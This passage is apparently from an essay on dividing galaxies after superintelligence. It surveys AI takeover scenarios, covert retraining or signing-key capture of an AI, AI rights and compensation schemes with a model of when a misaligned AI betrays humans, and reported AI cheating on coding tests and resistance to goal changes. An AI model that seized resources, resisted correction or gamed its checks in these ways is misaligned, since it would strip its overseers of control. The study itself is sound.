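A company that promises galaxies can deliver them only if its AI does what the company asks. Equal shares, a ban on selling those shares and a reward for the safety researcher also depend on someone having the power to enforce them. If a superintelligence has that power and doesn't care who owns what, the choice between the four rules makes no difference.

### Why an AI might ignore the share register

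Lermen's case against galaxy ownership starts from how property works today. A share in an AI company is a database entry that has value because courts and police will enforce it. A superintelligence would be stronger than the courts and police. Suppose a chief executive had an AI that obeyed nobody else. Lermen doubts that the executive would step down just because the board had a legal right to fire them. An AI that obeyed nobody at all would have even less reason to respect that right. *On Owning Galaxies* compares today's owners to the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish.

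The AI could keep the universe and do whatever it liked with it. Or it could hand the universe to people, take their orders and perhaps make way for a newer AI one day. Lermen thinks it would obviously keep the universe. (This assumes that the AI wants something for itself. An AI that only wanted to carry out instructions wouldn't face this choice.)

Even an AI that formally respected property rights could end up with everything by persuading the owners to give it up. A nurse who struggles with a pension fund's small print would have no chance against a superintelligence trying to get their signature. Another forum writer adds that advertising, lobbying and small print are already legal, so much smarter firms could legally take everything from ordinary people.

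A large number of AIs might respect one another's property to avoid destructive fights, but Lermen sees no reason why they would include people in the arrangement. The biologist John Maynard Smith's model of animal conflict helps explain why. Suppose two animals want something worth 10, and the loser of a fight suffers harm worth 20. If both always fight, each wins half the time and ends up with −5 on average. Animals that defend what they already hold and back away from what others hold do much better, so respect for territory can evolve without anyone enforcing it. But this works only if fighting is dangerous for both sides, because an animal that never gets hurt gains 10 every time it attacks.

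Lermen's final argument is that even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over, and that people who had hurried AI along might end up with nothing, or worse. This counts only against dividing resources by ownership, since such an AI might accept equal shares.

Yudkowsky objects to treating human property law as if it were a law of physics. He compares this to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea.

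Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that an economy run by AIs will work badly if AIs can't own property. If they can, they will be the best investors and will eventually own nearly everything without stealing it. He also expects that if people lost their wealth too slowly, AIs might band together and take the rest, as powerful groups have often done to rich but powerless ones. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, likewise doubts that people would stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start.

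### An AI that follows its specification

Scott Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, and had already warned in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that normal property relations might lose all meaning. But he maintains that property surviving is one possibility among many.

An AI aligned with the moral good might redistribute everything, as Lermen expects. Alexander thinks such an AI would be very hard to build, that mainstream alignment research isn't aiming for it, and that companies have no reason to change course. Companies now publish a specification, a document describing how their AI should behave, and train the AI to follow it. Alexander thinks that if people survive, it may be because this approach worked. The AI would have roughly the instructions of a good remote worker: serve users well, obey the law, don't embarrass the company, and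 defer to a board that can change the rules in certain circumstances. Governments would get a place on the board once they understood what was at stake.

An AI like this would have no instructions to abolish property. Alexander expects the step from a good remote worker to superintelligence to be quick, so companies wouldn't have much time to switch to a different kind of alignment. Politicians would ask their superintelligences how to reach the far future safely, and would get extremely good advice. The people in charge of companies and governments are mostly rich and like the present order. Anyone who wanted a revolution would face the usual difficulties with very little time, so money and shares could survive mainly because nobody replaced them.

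Alexander also thinks a chief executive would find it hard to seize control, and compares the attempt to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison patients the director dislikes. A public specification that told the AI to obey the chief executive would alarm the staff, the shareholders and the government. To make the AI obey them secretly, the executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could kill everyone, including the plotters. The new team would then have to retrain every important model, probably for months, without anyone reporting them. The company would also need a big enough lead to defy every other company and country.

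### Who can change the specification?

Some of Alexander's critics worry less about a lone plotter than about the people who are supposed to stop one. A whole company might agree to align its AI with the company's interests and lie about it. Somebody could also take over in small steps. For instance, engineers might train the AI to follow whichever document carries the company's digital signature, which sounds like a sensible precaution. Whoever had the signing key could then sign a new version at the last moment, and the AI would follow it.

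If control of the AI decides who gets what, owning shares may not help much. Most shareholders, including the nurse's pension fund, have no say in which goals engineers train an AI to pursue. One ending of AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, leaves a committee of government and business leaders in charge. A reader took this to mean that the committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists once replaced landed aristocrats. Alexander replied that a committee drawn from the existing elite might well keep money in use, and that the scenario does mention billionaires becoming trillionaires. But AI 2027 also says that no tycoon will rank with the few people who control the AIs. Unless the founder was on the committee, the founder's four million galaxy shares would then depend on its goodwill.

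The committee might still use shareholdings to divide space. One commenter imagines a company's directors giving each shareholder a region in proportion to their stock, because that would come closest to the directors' legal duty. The commenter puts the chance of this at about 1 or 2 per cent, and the chance of a superintelligence that ignores property at over 90 per cent. Another forum user thinks that people who had just conspired to take over the world would more naturally split it equally among themselves. Their shareholdings would vary widely, and the largest shareholders might not be part of the group.

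Even a 2 per cent chance of four million galaxy shares is worth 80,000 on average, so an investor who cares only about the number of galaxies might still want the stock.

### Surviving on a sliver

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov considers an outcome between humanity owning galaxies and going extinct, in which AIs keep almost everything and humanity survives indefinitely on the little they leave.

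People make farm animals suffer because they want meat. Nesov argues that a superintelligence with perfect technology would have no similar reason to mistreat people, because it would want nothing from them. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take almost none of its resources, so it would need to care about them only slightly, just as most people probably wouldn't want a civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. Nesov thinks AIs might pick up this much concern from human writing or from partly successful attempts at alignment.

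One reader doubts that slight concern is enough, and repeats Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels might not leave Earth its sunlight, even though Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the founder's $100 billion is about $45, and the founder doesn't give $45 to everyone who would like it. Nesov answers that billionaires can't afford to solve every problem that would be cheap to solve once, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. Readers also disagree about what to infer from humanity's own record. Some point to the money people spend on endangered species, and others to the species and indigenous peoples that nobody cared enough to save.

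Humanity could survive in Nesov's sense even if the nurse did not. The AI might scan everyone and rebuild them later if that would use the fewest resources. An AI willing to give humanity very little might keep only genetic data and internet archives and restart humanity from those. Nesov acknowledges that this would kill everyone now alive.

Suppose the AI spared everyone and left them just the Sun. Each person's equal share would be 2.5 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about 1/300 of the Moon's mass. Used as black hole fuel, it would run one human-sized mind for about 2 × 10²⁷ years. (If people divided the Sun by ownership instead, the founder would get as much matter as 67 Earths.) Nesov's main regret is that people with so little could never grow into minds comparable to the AIs in charge.

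He would therefore rather wait. If building AI now gets humanity a tiny share within ten years, waiting perhaps 1,000 years until people know how to build it safely might get them far more. Humanity would lose only about 3,000 galaxies through the delay. But the nurse would almost certainly be dead by then, unless medicine had stopped ageing or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) turned out to work.

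### Giving AIs something to lose

People might be able to protect their own property by letting AIs own some too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and can rewrite or delete it at will. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, the company would prefer to replace it with one with an 80 per cent overlap. An AI that understands this has a reason to resist, perhaps by attacking first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to act before it does.

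The table illustrates the problem with made-up payoffs.

| What people and AIs do | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 8 each |
| Only one attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 from mutual peace. With trade, a side that expects peace does best by keeping it. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

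Salib and Goldstein don't think a promise not to shut AIs down would be enough, because people could break it whenever it suited them. Threats of punishment wouldn't help either, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. No court could enforce a peace treaty, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer drug, and after billions of these both sides would have a lot to lose from a war. AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can, but probably not the right to vote.

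The argument is about AIs of "moderate power", which could do people great harm but would run some risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument may not work for an AI that could reliably defeat humanity and needs nothing from people, which is the kind of AI most likely to be dividing up galaxies. But they think people could stay useful to surprisingly capable AIs. If an hour of an AI's time is worth a million dollars, the AI saves money by paying a person $100 for a job that would take it one minute. But the person loses the job if a simpler machine can do it for less than the person's food costs.

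In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that owners leave one another's property alone for fear that their own would be taken next, and that if AIs owned property too, this fear would protect even people who did nothing useful and only collected rent. He gives the example of Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of private wealth. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but then no state's wealth would be safe. He also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80 per cent after the government seized the factories, although a civil war was also going on.

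Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objects that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make every AI useless, so any AI with savings should oppose that rule. Filan then supposes that the best AIs have 60 per cent of the jobs and could never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they might still not take people's property, because if they did, the AIs with the other 40 per cent would see this and might go on strike. But the best AIs could seize the strikers' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi suggests that the strikers could threaten to destroy the computers first, but then people's property would depend on how well AIs can threaten each other.

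These arguments are for protecting what people already own, and nobody owns the galaxies yet. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, whatever people do. In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, and the reply was that this depends partly on whether people can keep an advantage in producing some goods. If AIs held 99 per cent of all wealth when the universe was divided according to existing ownership, the founder would get 40,000 galaxy shares instead of four million, and the nurse would get a hundredth of a share.

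### What evidence would help?

History gives some support to both sides. The Spanish took a great deal from the Aztecs, but they also made members of the Aztec royal family into Spanish nobles, which made Mexico easier to run. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. According to a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to turn conquered China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. He concludes that conquerors seldom take everything. But the nobles helped to govern and the farmers paid taxes, so these cases suggest that conquerors benefit from sparing useful people, and are much weaker evidence of how they would treat people who have nothing to offer.

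The Cherokee are a more direct test of whether sharing a legal system protects the weaker side. They adopted modern farming, set up a government similar to the American one and signed treaties with the United States, which still forced them off their land in the 1830s. Assadi calls this irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and led to more expensive wars. He may be right, but the shared legal system still didn't protect the Cherokee.

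Filan worries that AIs could make the same mistake. Suppose each AI has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of someday seizing another's property, and a single seizure is enough to make everyone stop respecting ownership. With 200 AIs, the chance of at least one seizure is 63 per cent. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another to prevent this.

Tests of current AI systems bear more directly on Alexander's argument. One of his critics points out that AIs cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their specifications. Another commenter replies that developers accidentally reward this cheating in training, and that the models otherwise follow their specifications fairly well. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AIs resisted attempts to change their goals. It would be useful to know how AIs behave in situations their training didn't cover, especially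 if they think nobody is checking, although good behaviour in a chatbot is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Outsiders could also find out how many people at a company would have to cooperate to change its AI's goals secretly, because Alexander's hospital comparison is much too reassuring if three people would be enough.

The speed of AI progress matters too, because Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead that it needs nobody else. He uses a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could make faster and faster progress. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows. He thinks past data make the two about equally likely, but he puts the chance of runaway progress from software alone at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the AIs would have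 only a fixed supply of chips and the data they could produce themselves. Overall, he puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

The share prices of AI companies are almost no help, because investors have reason to ignore futures in which money is worthless.

### Why punishment fails between galaxies

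Suppose people do keep control of their AIs, and the nurse gets part of the Andromeda galaxy. If somebody steals it, the news takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth and a fleet takes at least as long to arrive, so the thief has at least five million years to use the stars or prepare for the fleet. News of a theft would never reach Earth from about nine galaxies in ten. People in neighbouring galaxies would hear sooner, but they would each rather strengthen their own defences and leave the war to somebody else.

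Forethought's August 2026 proposal for enforcing AIs argues that a rogue star system could do serious harm even if defences were so strong that no system could conquer another. It could waste resources in a race to seize unowned space, or create suffering on an enormous scale while its defences kept everyone else out. It might also set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. There are at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so if each star's system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going rogue, about a billion would.

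Contracts also become very hard to enforce. Suppose Alice, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds, which Bob, in Andromeda, values, and Bob agrees to run copies of Alice in return. If Bob cheats, Alice will keep creating blissful minds for millions of years before she finds out. She might never find out, since a computer running the wrong minds may look the same from a distance.

### An enforcing AI on every probe

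Forethought's solution is for every probe leaving the Solar System to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to police the settlers. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. The nightwatchman would always be strong enough to defeat anyone in the colony. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves however they liked.

To stay in control, the nightwatchman would have to monitor industrial growth and make sure that any new superintelligence was either on its side or too weak to interfere. It or a trusted delegate would also check how people used their computers. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's property, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would block any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that broke the rules against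 wasteful racing. People who made a contract with someone in another star system could ask the nightwatchmen in both systems to enforce it. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes to pay for shared goods, such as defence against aliens.

The rules could change after launch. If people voted for a new ban, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, an update would go out to every nightwatchman. But updates can't travel faster than light, so later ones would never reach the most distant colonies, and most settlers couldn't send a vote back to Earth. The rules on board at launch would therefore matter most, and Forethought would consider delaying the probes until people had thought carefully about those rules and knew more about the dangers.

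Under this system, a nurse with no army would be as secure as a founder with a large one. But the nightwatchmen would protect an unfair division as reliably as a fair one. If they set out with a list that gave the founder four million galaxies, people who later decided this was too much would have very little chance of changing it.

Forethought sees the same danger in the rules themselves, which could prevent moral progress for ever if they are too strict or too hard to change. If they are too narrow, people will find ways round them, and if they are too easy to change, the wrong people will change them.

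A design flaw could also be disastrous. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every nightwatchman has the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. If colonies use 100 different designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed. Variety is therefore safer if a failure harms only the colonies that use the flawed design, but more dangerous if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

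Many people would also hate living under permanent surveillance, even if the nightwatchman ignored nearly everything it saw. Forethought would allow looser checks for lesser offences, which might let a few people evade taxes, but not for anything that could cause vacuum decay. It wouldn't trust any present government with this technology, because a government could just as easily use it to track dissidents. It would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could give very strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

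The nightwatchmen might be able to switch themselves off once the universe's expansion had separated the groups of galaxies, because a disaster in one group could then no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But nobody could then stop people in one group of galaxies from creating huge numbers of suffering minds, and a small owner would have no protection from a larger one in the same group.

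## Claims of later people, copies and AI systems

If the nightwatchmen set out with a list giving two and a half galaxy shares to everyone alive, they would also enforce it against everyone born afterwards. A person born in 2150 would see little difference between the nurse and the founder, because both belonged to the group that was present at the division and took everything.

Hubinger calls this a "tyranny of the present", and it could happen without anyone being cruel. The nurse can't use 45 billion stars in one ordinary life, so nearly everyone who lives around those stars will be somebody else. The nurse would decide who could settle there and on what terms, either directly or through instructions carried by the probes. Universal rights would rule out slavery and torture, but they would still leave the nurse with a landlord's power over the people living there.

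The critic who defends equal shares accepts the description and doesn't mind it. The critic thinks it is rational for people alive now to pursue their aims with whatever they control. Anyone who cares about later generations can provide for them out of their own share, and many people probably would, since most parents try to leave something to their children. But a digital mind that a company creates to do a job would have nobody to inherit from. Locke's condition about leaving enough for others is also awkward for the critic, because it doesn't require those others to be alive already.

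### Choosing without knowing one's date of birth

Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will be. One of the critic's opponents supposes that they also don't know when they will be born, and concludes that even a selfish person would then refuse to let early people take everything.

Whether a selfish person who didn't know when they would be born would want later people to get equal shares depends on how much they value extra galaxies. Suppose eight billion people are alive at the division and eight trillion are born later. If the early people take everything, someone equally likely to be any of these people has about one chance in a thousand of getting 2.5 galaxies, or 0.0025 galaxies on average. If everyone gets the same share, that person gets 0.0025 galaxies for certain. Someone who valued each extra galaxy as much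 as the last would be indifferent. Almost anybody else would take the certain share, which still contains 45 million stars.

The critic refuses to reason from behind the veil of ignorance. Later people may differ systematically from present ones, perhaps because they have modified themselves, so the critic may never have had a real chance of being one of them. The critic also sees no need to commit to anything in advance, because the critic expects a superintelligence acting on their behalf to find any sound argument for giving later people more. This second point works only if owners would follow advice to give up most of their galaxies.

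Another participant doubts that anyone has a probability of being born early or late, and would instead weigh each possible life by how much its choices affect the outcome. This gives most weight to people living before the first probes leave, because much less will be left to decide afterwards. The method seems sensible for judging whose choices matter most, but not for dividing the galaxies, because having more power over the outcome is no reason to get a larger share.

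Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The way people divide the universe affects who meets whom and which minds anyone creates, so the person born in 2150 might never have existed under a more generous division. If life on the nurse's terms is worth living, that person can't complain that the division made them worse off, which makes it hard to describe them as the victim of a theft. Parfit thought a choice could still be wrong if the people it brought into existence were worse off than the different people who would have lived instead.

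### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls didn't apply his rule about helping the worst off to relations between generations, because later people can do nothing for earlier ones. He instead proposed a "just savings principle", under which each generation should save as much as it would want earlier generations to have saved, until society can support just institutions securely. After that, people have to preserve those institutions but don't have to keep making their descendants richer.

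Rawls worried partly that poor early generations would save too much for the benefit of richer later ones. After a singularity the danger is the opposite, since early people could take resources that nobody can replace. Norway withdraws only about 3 per cent of its oil fund a year, roughly the return it expects, so the fund can serve every later generation. Negentropy earns no return, so early people can provide it for later ones only by leaving some unused. Stars use up very little of it by shining, so most of what is left unused would remain available.

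By this standard the living could keep nearly everything. If they set aside 1 per cent of the reachable stars, about 3 × 10²¹ later people could each have two-thirds of Jupiter's mass, enough for one very long life. But Rawls also thought that great concentrations of wealth could make political equality worthless. A later person with that much, living among people who each own 45 billion stars, might have a vote but very little influence.

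### What 1 per cent growth does to a share

Two-thirds of a Jupiter is only a modest promise if there aren't too many people to keep it to. When a population grows at a yearly rate *g* and divides a fixed stock equally, each person's share after *t* years is

share now × *e*^(−*gt*)

At 1 per cent a year for 1,000 years, *gt* is 10, and the share falls by a factor of about 22,000 (or about 21,000 if the 1 per cent is added once a year instead of continuously). An equal portion would shrink from 45 billion stars to about two million. After roughly 3,100 years, it would be two-thirds of Jupiter's mass.

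People would feel crowded much earlier, because they couldn't have reached most of their stars yet. After 1,000 years the fastest probes would be 1,000 light-years away, and roughly ten million stars lie within that distance. The population would be 176 trillion, or about 18 million people per star, and each person's share of the stars would weigh about three-quarters as much as the Moon. Faster probes wouldn't solve this, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually overtakes that.

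The world's population now grows by less than 1 per cent a year, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere, so the population may stop growing. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks modern prosperity could instead be brief. If people can get only so much out of a fixed stock of resources, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then push it down to subsistence. Even a small group could drive that growth. If one person in a million belongs to a community that grows by 1 per cent a year, and everyone else's numbers stay constant, the community will be as large as the rest of humanity in about 1,400 years.

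Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Almost nobody would have chosen that outcome. He describes a similar process in space, where settlers who use everything they have to reproduce and claim more territory gradually displace settlers with other goals. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between rival powers, or defences good enough to let people ignore their neighbours might each prevent this.

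The rule for dividing resources determines whose share shrinks when a family grows. If shares pass by inheritance, a family that multiplies 22,000-fold splits its own galaxies 22,000 ways and the neighbours lose nothing. If people redivide everything equally every century, nearly all of the resources for that family's new members come from the neighbours. Giving later people equal shares therefore gives everyone a reason to produce more of them, which is a much bigger problem once producing a person takes a few seconds.

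### One founder, a trillion copies

Suppose the founder becomes a digital mind and makes 1,000 copies before the division. If each copy counts as a person, the founder and the copies get 1,001 equal shares. With eight billion other people, this would barely change the nurse's share. But if the founder made a trillion copies, they would get 99 per cent of everything, and the nurse's share would be a fiftieth of a galaxy. At 20 watts each, a trillion copies would need about as much power as the whole world uses today, but the founder would have to run them only on the day of the count.

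Counting the founder and all the copies as one lineage removes the incentive to make copies. A founder and 1,000 copies would split one person's equal share 1,001 ways. That seems fair on the first day, when they are practically the same person. A thousand years later they may have different friends and convictions, and a copy who never asked to exist would still get about a thousandth of what other people get because the founder chose to make copies.

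The founder could also get round the rule by making a "child" with 99 per cent of the founder's memories and a new name. One critic of *Plan A*, whose readers discussed this problem, would count clones as part of the same person and thinks that forcibly shaping other offspring to share their maker's aims might violate the scenario's universal rights. But parents have always passed on their values, and a founder who could design a child to agree with the founder from the start wouldn't need to use force.

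Another approach is to require anyone who creates a mind to give it property. The founder could then make as many copies as their own galaxies would support, without reducing the nurse's share. The amount required would also limit the population to 20 billion minds at once if each must have a whole galaxy share, or 3 × 10²³ if two-thirds of a Jupiter is enough.

The obvious drawback is that people without property couldn't have children. Anyone who had sold their galaxies would need a rich friend's permission to start a family, and most people today would find a wealth test for parents intolerable. Lawmakers could apply the test only to digital minds, but then digital parents would face a restriction that biological parents didn't, only because of what they run on. Somebody would also have to inspect every computer large enough to hold a person, though the nightwatchmen might be doing that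 anyway.

All these rules assume that people can count minds. Two computers might run the same mind in perfect sync. It isn't clear whether that would make one claimant or two, or whether two copies that later merged their memories would have to give back a share. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* makes a related criticism of later proposals by Bostrom and Shulman, calling them too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings its concepts don't fit.

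### Minds that get more out of each joule

Even with an honest count of minds, equal shares might not be fair if some minds benefit far more than others from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it is much better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. It might think thousands of times faster, feel pleasures more intense than any brain can produce, or have preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

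How much a digital mind should get depends on the purpose of the division. Suppose a human needs 1,000 units of energy for each unit of well-being, a digital mind needs one, and they have 1,001 units to share.

| Aim | Energy for the human | Energy for the digital mind | Well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 500.5 | 500.5 | 0.5 and 500.5 |
| Equal well-being | 1,000 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
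| Most well-being in total | 0 | 1,001 | 0 and 1,001 |

The digital mind has an overwhelming claim only if the aim is to maximize total wellbeing. Someone who wants everyone to be equally well off would give it almost nothing, because it needs so little. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would also favour the human here. So one can accept that super-beneficiaries could exist and still deny that they should get most of the universe's resources.

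The claims of large numbers of digital minds are harder to dismiss. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals but give the ease of making more digital minds as one reason to expect them. A single mind can outweigh a human because it feels more, or a trillion ordinary minds can do so together. An endowment rule would help only with the second case, by limiting how many minds are made.

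Equal incomes would also work badly in a mixed population of humans and digital minds. An energy ration just large enough for a mind running at Landauer's limit would be millions of times too small for a human brain. If incomes fell to that level, every human would starve, and there would be too few humans to change the policy by voting.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that would give digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Anyone who wants to maximize total well-being would get 99.99 per cent of what they could have hoped for. Humans would get two million galaxy shares, or about 4.5 million stars for each person now alive. That would be plenty for the nurse, but not for anyone who wanted to make a trillion copies of themselves.

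### Paying AI systems for cooperating

Like the safety researcher, some AIs may have a claim because they helped. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes promising to pay, after the singularity, any AI that wanted something different from what humans want but didn't help other AIs seize power. By then, humans should be able to check which AIs had cooperated, and could easily afford to pay them. Ordinary training can't secure the same cooperation if nobody can detect a betrayal until it is too late to correct it.

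In a simple version of the proposal's model, the AI cooperates if

*C* × *p* > (*T* − *C*) × *d*

*C* is what the payment is worth to the AI, *T* is what an AI takeover is worth to it, *p* is the chance that humans stay in control if it betrays them, and *d* is how much its betrayal lowers that chance. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, the payment is worth 1, and *p* is one half. If betrayal lowers humans' chance of staying in control by 0.1 percentage points, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 0.1, so the AI cooperates. If betrayal lowers it by a full percentage point, the right side is 0.99 and the AI betrays them. So a small payment can secure the cooperation of an AI that can't do much damage, but securing a powerful AI's cooperation would take a large part of the universe.

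The AI must also believe the promise. In the first case, it should cooperate only if it thinks the promise has at least a 20 per cent chance of being kept. According to the proposal, once humans have won, they might not want to spend resources on paperclips for an AI that likes paperclips. The proposal expresses the hope that they will anyway, because keeping the promise would be right and would take few resources, and because many of the people who made it would still be alive. Wei Dai's doubt that a future utilitarian would keep such a promise also applies here.

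Humans could build some trust by giving smaller rewards immediately. The proposal would reward an AI for admitting it was misaligned, perhaps by giving tens of thousands of dollars to a cause it cared about, or by letting it retire and run slowly on a secure computer. An AI that saw humans keep these promises would have some reason to believe the larger one. But developers couldn't build this reward into training, because that would teach every AI to confess, including the harmless ones.

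The proposal's most generous version gives an AI *x* per cent of all resources for reducing the risk of doom by *x* percentage points. That comes to 20,000 galaxy shares for each one-in-a-million reduction, 100 times what Kwa wanted for human helpers. Humanity would probably still be better off, since most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to an even chance of all of it. But the reward depends on how much harm the AI would have done without the offer. An AI that would have killed everyone could therefore receive a huge share, while one that was always safe would get nothing extra. The proposal would deduct any danger the AI had created itself, which removes the incentive to manufacture a crisis but doesn't help the harmless AI.

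A milder version would pay just enough to make cooperation comfortably worthwhile. Someone would still have to decide who counts as the recipient. A company may run a million instances of one model at once, and paying each instance 200 galaxy shares would use up 1 per cent of the universe.

### A tenth now, a tenth in a century

Later people, copies and AIs all lose if the living divide everything before anyone understands what these claimants are owed. *Plan A*'s supplement on governing space raises the option of releasing resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth and last round would come in ten billion years. The table assumes that the population grows by 1 per cent a year and splits each round equally.

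| Round | People | Galaxy shares each |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | 0.25 |
| In 100 years | 22 billion | 0.09 |
| In 1,000 years | 176 trillion | 0.00001 |

If nobody dies, people alive today would get all of the first round, 37 per cent of the second and almost none of the third. Early people would still get far more each than later people, but they couldn't take everything. People could also correct a bad rule between rounds, and the rules for copies and AIs might well need correcting.

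Fixed dates also favor people who are born earlier. If the first round took place in 2040, the second would come in 2140. The person born in 2150 would miss it by ten years and have to live until 3040 to collect anything. Giving each newborn something from the reserve would avoid this, but it would again reward multiplying.

The critic of *Plan A* who wants to ban sales of galaxies would release resources by distance instead. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now, and decide who gets each further shell, another 1,000 light-years deep, through some later contest or civic process. This would protect later people much more strongly. The first sphere contains about three parts in a hundred trillion of the reachable stars, but each person now alive would get roughly two-thirds of Jupiter's mass from it, enough for one very long life. Half of the reachable volume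 lies in the outermost fifth of the distance, so most of the universe would remain unallocated for billions of years.

The drawback is that only the people living at the edge of one shell would be close enough to settle the next. Waiting for a vote on Earth could take millions of years, and if they held the vote themselves, they would probably give themselves the next shell.

Early winners could also capture later rounds by making copies before each count, or by using the first round to become so powerful that the remaining rounds hardly mattered. *how to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make its advantage permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system, giving it perhaps a billion times as much energy as it had before. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks even a one-year lead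 in starting to build self-replicating industry would be decisive. Holding back distant galaxies would not prevent this, because the solar system would be part of the first round under either scheme.

People alive at any round could also cancel the later ones, since they would gain by voting to share out everything that was left. If there is a one-in-ten chance of this at each of the first nine rounds, the tenth has a 39 per cent chance of taking place as planned. Newcomers might block such a vote if there were enough of them. At 1 per cent growth, people born after the first round would be 63 per cent of the population by the second. But if people stopped dying and had few children, nearly all the voters would already have received a share.

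Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a mildly encouraging precedent. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* cites it in arguing that major new institutions should be explicitly temporary. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started to renegotiate after five years, and had permanent terms four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms weren't final. The permanent terms also reduced the power of the incumbent, the American member Comsat, which had started with about 61 per cent of the votes, by capping every member at 40 per cent. But the United States wanted other countries as customers and partners, while people who don't exist yet have nothing to bargain with.

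Later people would therefore depend on whoever guarded the reserve, which could be Forethought's nightwatchmen. Probes could leave at once carrying guards but no owners, so few galaxies would become unreachable during the wait. The guards would need instructions for what to do if people failed to agree on the next round. If the reserve then went to whoever could settle it first, the strongest owners would have a strong incentive to block an agreement. Keeping the reserve closed would remove that incentive, but a permanent deadlock would then leave most of the universe empty.

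## Who gains under which governance arrangement

If people reach no agreement, nobody holds galaxies in reserve and the nightwatchmen have no list to enforce. A few governments and companies choose when to launch, and each galaxy goes to whoever settles it first.

### No agreement

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) uses economic theory to model how colonists would behave in such a race. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system. Each colony grows for a while, then uses what it has built to launch "seeds" to other systems. Whatever colonists want, after enough generations the ones at the frontier will be descendants of those who travelled fastest.

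Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive to start new colonies. The colony could have launched earlier, with fewer seeds, and still had one survivor. Sooner or later some colony does this, and its descendants pull ahead. The pressure to hurry stops only when each frontier colony has, on average, exactly one successor:

*N*/*A* = 1

Frontier colonies turn nearly everything they make into seeds to launch, and most of these die on the way. The winners are those who care most about staying in front, and they enjoy very little of what they win. A founder who stopped to fill each star system with happy people would fall behind.

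Selection takes many generations, and there may not be many. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that selection has far less time if probes can fly straight to distant galaxies. In his model, the problem arises at the start, when the group with the most resources can take everything.

Suppose a group turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect engines, the probes' speed is

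*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

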